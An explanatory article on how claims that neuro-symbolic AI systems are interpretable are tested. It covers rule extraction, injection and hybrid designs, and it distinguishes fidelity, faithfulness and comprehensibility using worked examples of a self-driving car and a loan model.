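# How interpretability claims for neuro-symbolic AI systems are tested

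## What it means to call a neuro-symbolic system interpretable

A neuro-symbolic system is an AI system that combines a neural network with explicit symbols such as rules, logic, graphs or programs. Work on such systems became a distinct field in the 1990s. One of the most common reasons for building them is interpretability, roughly the hope that people can follow how a system arrives at its answers if part of it consists of readable rules.

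A neural network is made of simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next units. Training adjusts the weights, of which there may be millions or far more, until the outputs fit a set of examples. What the network learns is spread over all of those weights, and a single weight usually means nothing by itself. A symbolic rule is a statement such as "if the patient is over 60 and smokes, the risk is high". Anyone who can read it can check whether it applied in a given case. MYCIN, an early medical expert system made of such rules, could show its users which of them had led to a diagnosis (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, *Symbols and Neurons*, 2026). But hand-written rules work poorly on photographs or speech, which networks handle well.

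### Three ways of joining networks and rules

In rule extraction, an algorithm derives rules or a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in an answer) from a trained network to describe its behaviour. The result is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. The network is unchanged and still makes the decisions.

In injection, developers instead write down rules they already believe and build them into the network's structure or training, for example by adding a penalty whenever its outputs break a rule. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025) treat extraction and injection as complementary, because extraction lets people inspect a network and injection gives them some control over it. They catalogued 132 extraction methods and 117 injection methods.

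In a hybrid, symbols take part in the prediction itself. Typically a network turns raw input into symbols, and a reasoning program computes the answer from them. Stan and colleagues sorted 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025 into these three families and counted 79 on extraction, 71 on injection and 123 on hybrids. The families overlap, since one system can take in rules during training and yield rules afterwards. Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, compare two other groupings, one with six types and one with three, and find the six types so narrow that many applications are hard to place.

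### A car that stops for red lights and pedestrians

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a self-driving car as its running example, simplified slightly here. A neural network converts an image from a dashboard camera into probabilities for two concepts, "red light" and "pedestrian". A concept is a named intermediate symbol that a network predicts and the symbolic part of the system uses. The symbolic layer, which is the part that computes with explicit symbols when the system makes a prediction, then applies one rule: stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, otherwise go.

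Suppose that for some image the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. DeepProbLog, a programming language for neuro-symbolic systems, considers every combination of the two concepts being present or absent. If the concepts are independent, the probability of both is 0.18, of a red light alone 0.72, of a pedestrian alone 0.02, and of neither 0.08. The car should stop in the first three cases, so the probability of "stop" is their sum, 0.92, and the car stops.

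Logic Tensor Networks, another well-known hybrid, first take the single most probable combination of concepts and then choose the action that best satisfies the rule. On this image, that gives the same answer. But if both concepts had a probability of 0.4, DeepProbLog would compute 0.64 for "stop" and the car would stop. The most probable single combination would be "neither", at 0.36, so a car built on Logic Tensor Networks would drive on. Both cars use the same rule and concept values, so even in a system this small, the printed rule is not quite a full account of how the decision is made.

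The same rule can also be applied only during training. In a method called the Semantic Loss, the network outputs the concept probabilities and, separately, an action. Training adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the total probability of the concept combinations that fit the correct action. With the first set of figures, the penalty is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08, for an image whose correct action is "stop", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.5, for an image whose correct action is "go". This pushes the network towards concepts that agree with the actions. After training, the rule is no longer used, and the car takes its action straight from the network. Marconato and colleagues point out that nothing then prevents the network from choosing an action that contradicts the rule.

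A third car contains only a network that maps images to "stop" or "go", with no rule or concepts. People label some images for red lights and pedestrians, and an extraction algorithm finds that the rule "stop if red light or pedestrian" reproduces the network's decisions well.

### Four claims that share one word

All three cars come with the same readable sentence, and an author could call any of them interpretable, but the claim would mean something quite different for each car.

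Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the model it explains. If the rule extracted from the car's network agrees with the network on 97 of 100 test images, the rule has a fidelity of 97 per cent. The rule is compared with the network, not with the right answer, so if the network wrongly drives through a red light in one of the images, a rule with perfect fidelity makes the same mistake.

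Suppose this network actually responds to the brake lights of the car ahead. Drivers brake for red lights and for pedestrians, so in traffic the rule and the network agree almost all the time, but on an empty road the car runs the light. The rule has high fidelity but lacks faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language processing whose definitions also apply here, states that inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The paper identifies this as an assumption that existing tests of faithfulness rely on and does not set out to defend it, and the assumption fails for the brake-light network.

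The car trained with the Semantic Loss can fail in the same way for a different reason. Its action may not depend on its "red light" output, even if both are right on every image.

In the hybrid car the action does depend on the concepts, because the symbolic layer has nothing else to work with. Here the trouble can sit in the names. Developers usually train such a system on the correct actions only, since labelling every concept in every image is expensive. A network that reports "red light" for pedestrians as well as for red lights then makes no mistakes that training could correct, because both call for a stop. The car stops for a man crossing the road, and the explanation on the screen reads "red light". The decision did pass through that symbol, so the explanation is faithful, and it is also false about the street. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut: correct outputs from concepts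 that do not mean what their names say. (A related fault is concept leakage, in which concept values carry information about the answer beyond what the names convey.)

Comprehensibility is the degree to which the people an explanation is meant to help can use it correctly, for example to predict what the system will do. One short rule about red lights is easy to use. A complete traffic code with several hundred concepts might match the car's behaviour exactly, determine every decision and use every word in its ordinary sense, and people might still be unable to work out from it what the car would do at the next junction. Stan and colleagues state that symbolic form alone does not guarantee interpretability, which also depends a good deal on the size of the rules, the logical format and the presentation.

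People can also make good predictions and decisions using an explanation that is not faithful. Anyone who knew only the extracted rule would predict the brake-light car correctly in ordinary traffic. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a more extreme case, in which a system highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights don't reflect how the system reached its answer. Those users rely on plausibility, or how convincing an explanation seems, which can rise or fall independently of faithfulness.

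*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a recent attempt at a general theory, sets three requirements for a model to be interpretable to a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user. The concepts must fully determine the output, so that changing the background of an image, for example, makes no difference if the concepts stay the same. And the model must combine concepts only in ways the user can reason through, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions. These requirements correspond fairly closely to meaning, faithfulness and comprehensibility. None corresponds to fidelity, presumably because fidelity compares two models and the theory concerns a single model that needs no surrogate.

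### Disagreement over the definition

Researchers have not agreed on which of these claims the word "interpretable" should cover. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, and noted little consensus on what it is or how to evaluate it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) still described the lack of a formal, agreed definition as a failure of the research community, and Barbiero and colleagues call the formal conditions an open question. Usage also varies outside the theory papers. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that 10 of 15 interviewees agreed that interpretability means understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. Its literature review found that some authors treat "interpretability"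 and "explainability" as synonyms and others do not.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability as primarily a feature of a model's form, independent of the data, knowledge about the subject and the particular values of the weights. Two cars run by neuro-symbolic systems can have exactly the same form and differ only in their weights, even if one has a sound "red light" concept and the other confuses red lights with pedestrians. They are equally interpretable by that definition, but the second car fails the first requirement of Barbiero and colleagues' definition, which is relative to a user. Both papers are internally consistent, so a reader learns very little from the statement that a system "is interpretable" until its author says which claim is meant.

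### What an explanation covers and where it comes from

A local explanation gives the reasons for a single decision, such as that the car stopped at this junction because "red light" was true. A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general, as the stopping rule does. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a rejected loan applicant needs a local explanation, while someone looking for bias across all of a bank's decisions needs a global one. Evidence for one kind of explanation does not automatically support the other, because a rule may describe the brake-light car well on average and still give the wrong reason for a particular stop.

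Interpretability can be post-hoc or by design. A post-hoc explanation is made for a model that is not itself readable, and extracted rules are the standard neuro-symbolic example. A system is interpretable by design if its own decision process is meant to be readable without a separate explanation. Researchers who build hybrids usually claim this second kind. Injection falls between the two. Michel--Delétie and Sarker's *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* describes approaches that use training to make a network's decisions easier to interpret while leaving its core structure alone. Many researchers consider interpretability by design safer because a post-hoc explanation may misdescribe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, argue that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs testing, and that explanations from such models should face the same tests of faithfulness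 as post-hoc ones.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed the most familiar way of sorting interpretability tests, by how much of the real situation each test keeps. They give no neuro-symbolic examples, but the car example can be used to illustrate each kind of test.

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation, real users do a real task. Safety engineers might investigate real faults in the car, some with access to its concept values and rule and some without, and the experimenters would count how many faults each group found. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how well the engineers do when other people provide the explanations. Such studies are slow and need scarce experts.

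Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task. In forward simulation, members of the public could see the rule and the concept values for an image and predict whether the car will stop, regardless of whether it should. In a harder variant, they say what would have to change for a stopped car to go.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. Researchers compute a proxy, a formal quantity that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of conditions in the rules extracted from the car's network. This is inexpensive and repeatable. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the kind of model in question, or the proxy itself, corresponds to what people understand. Without such experiments, the number of conditions doesn't show whether people understand the rules. Michel--Délétie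 and Sarker observe that researchers generally assess interpretability themselves, so the people who built the system tend to choose the proxy.

The three levels roughly rank evidence of comprehensibility, with the best at the top. They do not rank evidence of faithfulness this way if Jacovi and Goldberg are correct that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The engineers in the first experiment might find more faults with the help of a rule that the car never uses, so someone has to test the car to learn whether it uses the rule.

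## Arguments from the design of the system

Many researchers who build neuro-symbolic systems see no need to test whether they are interpretable. They argue that their system computes its answers by applying readable rules to readable symbols, so anyone can read how it reached an answer. This argument from design is the most common support for a claim of interpretability, and it requires only a description of the architecture. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers "proclaim interpretability axiomatically", with no further explanation. The argument also has a stronger form, which gives the claim substantial support for some systems.

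### Rudin's case for readable models

The best-known defence of readable models comes from outside neuro-symbolic research. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts and hospitals should use models people can read directly, instead of relying on explanations added to unreadable ones. An explanation that matched the unreadable model in every case could replace it, so if the model is still needed, the explanation must sometimes be wrong. If the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a reader cannot tell which cases those are.

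A simple model fitted to a system's outputs can mislead about how the system works, even when the two agree closely. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with race, and that the journalists should not have assumed that the two models used the same information.

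For comparison, she prints a complete model that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its error rates on these records are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. CORELS finds the list of rules that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty per rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule stays only if it removes at least one percentage point of error.

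The argument from design is nearly complete for this model, because the three rules are the whole computation and a defendant can check the result by hand. The argument is much stronger because the inputs, age and prior offences, come from written records. In a neuro-symbolic system, a network supplies the inputs to the rules, so an input such as "red light" is itself a prediction, and the rule does not explain why the network made it. Rudin limits her claim that readable models usually lose little accuracy mainly to data with naturally meaningful features, and she concedes that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability.

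Her example from vision is a network that compares parts of a photograph, such as a bird's head, with typical parts from its training images, then adds up the weighted similarities to name the species. She calls these explanations the actual computations of the model. That is true of the sum, but the explanations don't show why the network finds two heads similar. Most hybrid systems leave the same step unexplained.

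### Tracing a wrong answer to a wrong symbol

A more practical argument is that readable symbols help people find mistakes. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CLEVR, a collection of questions about images of simple objects. Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, identified the objects in an image and their properties, and a program computed the answer from those symbols. One question asked for the material of a green cylinder the same size as a yellow metallic cube. The correct answer was "metal", but the system answered "rubber".

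The intermediate symbols showed where the error was. Gemini had labelled the cylinder as rubber, an understandable mistake because its material is hard to make out in the image, and the program had passed the label on. If Gemini had answered the question directly, the mistake would have been much harder to locate. Such models can write out their reasoning step by step, but Stein and colleagues note that this text is not guaranteed to reflect how the model reached its answer.

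This advantage matters to people who have to repair a system, but the evidence for it is a single illustration, with no count of how often or how quickly people find faults this way. The search began because someone already knew that the answer was wrong. People have no such reason to check correct answers, which is worrying given a result from Stein and colleagues. They examined the CLEVR questions that Scallop, a system that trains its own network, answered correctly and the Gemini-based system got wrong. Scallop's intermediate symbols were correct for only 14 per cent of these questions. The questions are a selected and probably difficult set, so the figure does not describe Scallop in general. Still, a trace for any of the other 86 per cent would have shown a valid computation, a correct answer and at least one false statement about the picture.

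### Bounded reasoning and shared meaning

In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write that neuro-symbolic models can "typically be regarded as interpretable by design". For this to hold, the complexity of the symbolic reasoning must be bounded, and the symbols must mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts.

When both hold, a user can trace how the system produced a prediction and which symbols it used, and can correct a wrong symbol to improve the result. The paper sets no number for the bound and reports no experiment, so it is best read as a statement of what the argument requires.

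Agreement on meaning covers numbers as well as names. Suppose a network outputs the values 0.7 and 0.2. If these are probabilities of independent events, the probability of both is their product, 0.14. A generic network that receives these values can learn to combine them differently, and Marra and colleagues point out that forcing its output to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't make the output a probability in the intended sense. DeepProbLog multiplies correctly because its designers built the rules of probability into the symbolic layer, but it still depends on the network to supply sensible probabilities for each image.

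The first condition can usually be checked by looking at the system and counting. The second depends on what the trained network has learned, which the design does not determine. A diagram with a box labelled "red light" looks the same whether the network has learned to recognise red lights or is using a reasoning shortcut.

Marra and colleagues also state that a trace is faithful to the explicit symbolic computation but does not explain how the network produced its symbols. For the car, the trace "red light, therefore stop" fully accounts for the second half of the decision, but the first half, from camera image to "red light", happens inside an ordinary neural network. They suggest studying that half with the tools researchers use on other networks, for example by identifying the circuits that do particular jobs. Those tools produce post-hoc explanations, so a full account of a hybrid's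 decision includes the kind of explanation that the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

The symbolic part can at least reduce the number of network outputs that need explaining. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts with the symbolic part and looks for a set of symbols sufficient to fix the answer. It then explains only the network outputs in that set, each separately. If the car reports a red light and no pedestrian, "red light" alone is enough to make it stop, so nobody has to explain why the network saw no pedestrian. If it reports neither, both outputs need explaining, because either one could have changed the answer. The paper motivates this method by saying that the interaction of the two components obscures a system's decisions, which is rather far from the claim that such systems explain themselves.

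### Rules that disappear after training

These arguments work only if the rules are present when the system makes a prediction. In the car trained with the Semantic Loss, the rules act only as a penalty during training, so there is no record of how they contributed to an action, and a "red light" output printed next to the action does not explain it. Marra and colleagues count this as a reason to keep the symbolic component explicit, because people can then inspect how the predicted symbols relate to the rules and how they contribute to the prediction.

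Researchers can still claim that the network in a penalty-based system has learned to obey the rule. Because this claim is about behaviour, they would have to support it by counting violations on new inputs. Penalties permit trade-offs, as Marra and colleagues note, so a network may occasionally violate the rule if doing so improves its performance elsewhere.

A shield is an intermediate case. It is an explicit layer that checks each proposed action against a formal specification and can block or repair it. Suppose the car's network chooses the actions and a shield overrules it whenever the concept "red light" is true and the proposed action is "go". The rule is now explicit at prediction time and fully explains every override, but it doesn't explain the stops that the network chose by itself, which may be nearly all of them. In the DeepProbLog car, by contrast, the explicit rule produces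 the decisions.

### When each step is readable and the whole is not

The condition of bounded complexity has a longer history. Lipton distinguished several meanings of a transparent model, two of which matter most here. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Rules written in ordinary words are usually decomposable, but whether they are simulatable depends on how many there are. Lipton therefore denied that rule-based systems are intrinsically interpretable and thought an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

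He also distinguished two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions before each answer can have more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to study, but anyone could follow the 20 questions that lead to one answer. Rudin uses the same distinction to describe a model with good local explanations but a poor global one. A bank's model might contain hundreds of separate grounds for refusing a loan, but a rejected applicant would need to see only one that applied, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of late accounts.

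Every step in a proof of 5,000 steps may apply a simple rule, which makes the proof perfectly decomposable. The proof is transparent in principle because every step is visible, but almost nobody will read it. A reader who spent ten seconds on each step would need about 14 hours, and could finish without knowing which steps mattered.

Neuro-symbolic systems can reach this size with very few rules. DeepProbLog had four combinations to consider for the car's two concepts, but twenty yes-or-no concepts would give it 1,048,576. Some sets of rules allow shortcuts, but Marra and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is extremely hard in general. They also list as an attraction of neuro-symbolic AI that symbolic solvers can reason over millions of variables, which no human can do. That may well be a good reason to build a hybrid, but it is hard to reconcile with their own condition for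 calling one interpretable. An author who claims both benefits for the same system should explain what readers are expected to read.

Designers can limit a model's size in advance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses Lipton's criteria, caps the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable, meaning that a person can work through them in a reasonable time. Such a cap is easy to verify but harder to choose because, as Lipton admits, what counts as a reasonable time is subjective. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, a limit that most neuro-symbolic programs would exceed.

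### Checkpoints inside a larger model

To address the problem of size, Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, proposes that large AI models should expose a limited number of readable checkpoints while they compute, and leave the rest opaque. People must be able to understand a checkpoint directly, without a separate tool that works out its meaning afterwards. A checkpoint must also be "causally intervenable by construction", meaning that the later computation has to depend on it, so that changing its value has well-defined consequences.

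The DeepProbLog car meets the second requirement. If an engineer sets "red light" to 0 in the earlier example, the probability of "stop" falls from 0.92 to 0.2 and the car drives on. The engineer can work this out on paper beforehand. In the Semantic Loss car, the same change to the "red light" output would not change the action.

Yang wants several checkpoints inside the computation, because a single one shows only one cross-section and can't show which step caused a bad output. The existing system NLProlog comes close to this design. It reasons through a chain of symbolic proof steps, and within each step an opaque neural score measures how similar two pieces of text are. Yang thinks making the whole model readable would go too far, because large networks store many more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap, and would lose most of that capacity if every direction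 had to stand for one concept.

The paper's example is a customer-service system that handles a refund request. The refund amount is a checkpoint, so the company can inspect and change it before any money moves. The company can cap refunds at 100 dollars, for instance, even if nobody understands how the system arrived at the amount. The example therefore mainly shows the benefit of control over a value, which is different from insight into how the system produced it.

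*Generative Interpretability* is a position paper without experiments, and Yang concedes that most existing neuro-symbolic models have a small neural component and handle one narrow task. The requirement of native meaning is also weaker than it sounds, because even if developers fix the list of concepts in advance, as Yang expects, a network must still fill in their values.

### Learnable rules and readable rules

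The symbolic part can also become unreadable if the system has to learn it. Graf and Emami (2024) found this in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* when they trained controllers for heating and cooling in simulated buildings. Their hand-written controller had three rules. It effectively switched the cooling off while electricity was expensive, cooled the house to 15°C if a price rise was coming, and otherwise aimed for 20°C.

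An ordinary decision tree would express this well, but the usual way of training networks cannot adjust one. That method nudges each number in the direction that reduces the error, and a slight change to a sharp threshold usually changes no output at all, so it gives no hint of which direction is better. Graf and Emami therefore used differentiable decision trees. Each branching point forms a weighted sum of all the inputs and follows one branch with probability

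σ(γ(w · x − c)),

and the other branch with the remaining probability. Here x stands for the inputs, w for their weights, c for the threshold and γ for the sharpness, while σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the weighted sum exceeds the threshold by 0.1, a sharpness of 1 gives a probability of about 0.52, and a sharpness of 100 gives more than 0.9999.

Graf and Emami sum up the trade-off in setting the tree's sharpness as "the more learnable, the less interpretable". At low sharpness, every case goes partly down every branch, and the action is an average over the whole tree. Such a tree is easy to train but is hardly a rule any more. At high sharpness, the tree branches like a set of rules, but training becomes numerically unstable. Trees that started from the hand-written rules mostly stayed close enough to them that rounding the weights to 0 or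 1 could recover readable rules, but trees that started from random values did not.

This probably does not hold in general. In the same paper, logical neural networks, whose units behave like "and" and "or" with adjustable weights, nearly always ended up with weights of 0 or 1. Given the template "if it is hot and some random signal is true, turn on the air conditioning", one learned to ignore the random signal. Graf and Emami acknowledge that these were toy problems constructed so that the best solution was a clean rule, and they judged readability by inspecting the weights themselves. Their results do show that a particular model can be uninterpretable after training even if its architecture is "interpretable by design", so authors should at least print the rules their system learned.

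### What the design can establish

Some properties follow from the design. If the symbolic layer computes the output at prediction time, and the network has no other route to the output, then the output depends only on the concept values and the rules. A programmer can confirm this by reading the code, and an experiment would add little. A trace of the symbolic computation is therefore faithful to that computation, and anyone with enough time can calculate what the system would do with different concept values. Lipton accepts this sort of evidence. He asks authors to say which form of transparency they mean, and adds that they can then show it directly.

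The design of the symbolic layer does not show that the whole decision is interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg use attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to the words in a text, as a cautionary example. Because the network uses those weights to compute its output, researchers had described attention as inherently interpretable, until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful explanations. One likely reason is that a network often mixes information from neighbouring words into each word before it applies the weights, so a high weight on one word may partly reflect the others. Concepts can have the same problem through concept leakage, where a concept's value also carries other information, and this would not show in the code of the symbolic layer.

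When a hybrid system applies explicit rules to concepts, its design can establish that the trace faithfully shows how the system gets from those concepts to its output. Whether the concepts match their names depends on training and data, and whether people can use the trace depends on its length and on the people themselves. The argument from design does not apply to rules extracted from a neural network, because the network does not contain those rules. Researchers have to measure how well the rules agree with the network.

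## Measurements on extracted rules: fidelity and size

Rule extraction produces a second model, and researchers who offer it as an explanation of the original usually support it by measuring how often the two models agree and how long the rules are. Both measures are easy to compute. Rule sets and decision trees are still the most common explanations in the studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed, so these measures probably make up a large part of the published evidence for interpretability.

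### How extraction works

Most extraction algorithms have three steps. They collect information about the network by running inputs through it or reading its weights. They fit rules or a tree to its outputs. Then they prune, deleting rules and conditions that contribute little, or instead limit how long the rules can grow.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe TREPAN, an algorithm from the mid-1990s that uses only the network's outputs. It relabels the training examples with those outputs, then grows a decision tree to predict the new labels. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of examples towards the bottom of the tree, where each branch receives only a few. TREPAN can generate more by drawing a random value for each feature, within the limits set by the tests higher up the branch, and running the result through the network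 to get a label. A branch stops growing once the network gives almost all the examples that reach it the same label, and the whole tree stops growing at a size limit. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 examples to choose each test, and the size limit was 15 tests.

Researchers call methods like TREPAN "pedagogical" and methods that inspect the weights "decompositional". *Measuring Trustworthiness in Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2023) also uses these terms. Suppose a unit in a loan network adds 3 if the applicant has a steady job, 2 for owning a home and 2 for savings, and switches on if the total exceeds 4. A decompositional algorithm can search through the combinations and write the unit as the rule "a steady job, and a home or savings or both". It does the same for every other unit, then substitutes the rules for early units into the rules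 for later ones until only inputs and outputs remain.

Treating units as simply on or off is an approximation, and the substitutions make the rules grow quickly. Craven and Shavlik found that one common type of decompositional algorithm typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand. TREPAN needs no assumptions about the units and works on any model that produces outputs for the inputs it is given, but its only information about the network comes from the inputs it tries.

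Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, use both weights and outputs. Their main task is to explain a network that assigns scientific papers to topics, based on the words in each paper and in papers up to two citation links away. The network's scores are weighted sums, so they can calculate from the weights which words determine a given answer. They start with all the words and remove them one at a time, putting a word back if some combination of the removed words could change the topic. The remaining words form a minimal set that guarantees the answer. They then fit one decision tree to the network's answers for all the papers, with tests such as whether a particular word belongs to a paper's minimal set.

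### Four criteria, and why accuracy cannot replace fidelity

The usual criteria for extracted rules come from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Accuracy is the share of new cases that the rules classify correctly, while fidelity is how closely the rules match the network's behaviour. Consistency requires that rule sets extracted after different training runs classify new cases in the same way. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. *Understanding the data*, an overview of extraction methods, groups all four under the "quality" of the rules and separately considers the types of rules that an algorithm can produce and how closely it analyses the inside of the network.

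For N test cases,

Fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[r(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[r(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here r(xᵢ) is the rules' answer for case i, f(xᵢ) is the network's answer, and yᵢ is the correct answer. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The formulas differ only in the last term, and authors confuse the two quantities. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) drops the word "fidelity" because other papers often use it to mean agreement with the training data instead of with the network.

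Another shortcut is to infer fidelity from the accuracies of the rules and the network, although anyone who has both sets of answers can count how often they agree. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports rules that were right in 94 per cent of cases, against 96.3 per cent for their network, and treats such closeness as a sign of high fidelity. Two models that are both right about a case must agree on it, so these two can disagree on at most 9.7 per cent of cases, the 3.7 per cent that the network got wrong plus the 6 per cent that the rules got wrong. They must disagree on at least 2.3 per cent, the difference between their accuracies. Fidelity is therefore between 90.3 and 97.7 per cent, which is fairly high even at the lower end. But the inference fails for weaker models. One of Cavalcante and Rocha's networks is right about only 61.7 per cent of papers, so rules with the same accuracy could disagree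 with it on up to 76.6 per cent of them.

Craven and Shavlik did count the disagreements between a network and the tree that TREPAN extracted from it, and their results on DNA show that a small difference in accuracy can hide many of them. The task was to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The network was right in 90.6 per cent of cases and the tree in 87.6 per cent, but they agreed in only 85.7 per cent, which makes 143 disagreements per 1,000 sequences. With only two possible answers, exactly one model was right in each disagreement, and given their accuracies, the tree must have been right in about 56 of them. The network made 94 mistakes per 1,000, so the tree reproduced fewer than 40 of them. Someone who studied the tree to learn where the network goes wrong would therefore miss most of its errors.

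Extracted rules can be more accurate than the network they came from. *NeuroRule* (2026) reports tests on three clinical datasets in which extracted rules were usually slightly less accurate than the networks on familiar kinds of data, but more accurate on data unlike the training examples. The paper attributes this to the rules having learned the underlying principles of the data, which may be true. The added accuracy is useful if the rules will replace the network, but wherever the rules are right and the network is wrong, they do not describe what the network does.

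### A rule with 95 per cent fidelity that explains no rejection

Suppose a bank's network approves 950 of 1,000 loan applications and rejects the other 50. The rule "approve everyone" agrees with the network 950 times, so the rule's fidelity is 95 per cent. That is higher than three of the four figures Craven and Shavlik reported for TREPAN. But the rule explains none of the rejections, and rejected applicants are the most likely to want an explanation.

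A second rule, "reject anyone with a recent missed payment", might match 40 of the 50 rejections but also reject 20 applicants the network approved. It agrees with the network in 930 + 40 = 970 cases, for a fidelity of 97 per cent. By fidelity alone, it is only slightly better than approving everyone, which scores 95 per cent.

The difference shows when fidelity is calculated separately for the applicants the network approved and those it rejected. "Approve everyone" has a fidelity of 100 per cent on approvals and 0 per cent on rejections, an average of 50. The missed-payment rule gets 97.9 and 80 per cent, an average of about 89. It is also useful to check the applicants this rule rejects. The network approved 20 of those 60, so a third of the rule's predicted rejections are wrong.

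Fidelity figures for a rare answer are uncertain because they come from few cases. With 40 matches out of 50, the margin of error is roughly 11 percentage points. A test set of 100 applications would contain only about five rejections, too few for a reliable estimate.

Coverage is the share of cases to which a rule applies. A set of rules might cover 600 of the 1,000 applications and agree with the network on all 600. Its author could then truthfully report a fidelity of 100 per cent on the covered cases, even if all 50 rejections were among the other 400. Many rule sets end with a default such as "otherwise approve", which raises coverage to 100 per cent but gives no reasons for the decisions it makes. An author who reports coverage should therefore exclude the default from the count, or at least report how many cases it decides.

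None of these measurements shows that the rules and the network rely on the same information. Researchers have deliberately built rule lists that have high fidelity but hide what information a model uses.

### Which inputs, and which network

A fidelity score applies only to the set of inputs it was measured on. If the test set for the brake-light car came only from traffic, it would contain no empty roads, so reporting fidelity separately for each answer would not help.

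One remedy is to generate inputs, as TREPAN does while it builds a tree. But TREPAN draws each feature separately, so for a loan network it could produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. If the tree agrees with the network on such a case, that is of no use to real applicants, and a disagreement may not matter to them either. Craven and Shavlik avoided this problem by calculating their published fidelity on real examples that they had set aside. An auditor with access to the network could also make plausible changes to the 50 rejected applications, such as a slightly higher income or one fewer missed payment. This would produce thousands of cases close to the decision, which the network could label with little computation.

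Another remedy is to hold back data of a different kind, such as data from another region or a later year. *NeuroRule* compares accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data in this way. The same split would work for fidelity, and authors should report the two results separately, since an average would hide a failure on the smaller set.

Some properties of a rule set can be checked without test data. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* defines two, both over every possible input. Rules are consistent, in a different sense from that of the 1995 survey, if some network could satisfy all of them at once. They are exhaustive if they never allow more than one answer for an input. For a bank's loan network, the rules "approve anyone who earns over 50,000" and "reject anyone with a missed payment" are inconsistent, because some high earners have missed a payment. The first rule alone is consistent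 but not exhaustive, since it doesn't determine the answer for people who earn less. A rule set can pass both checks and still bear no relation to the network's behaviour, so fidelity must be measured as well.

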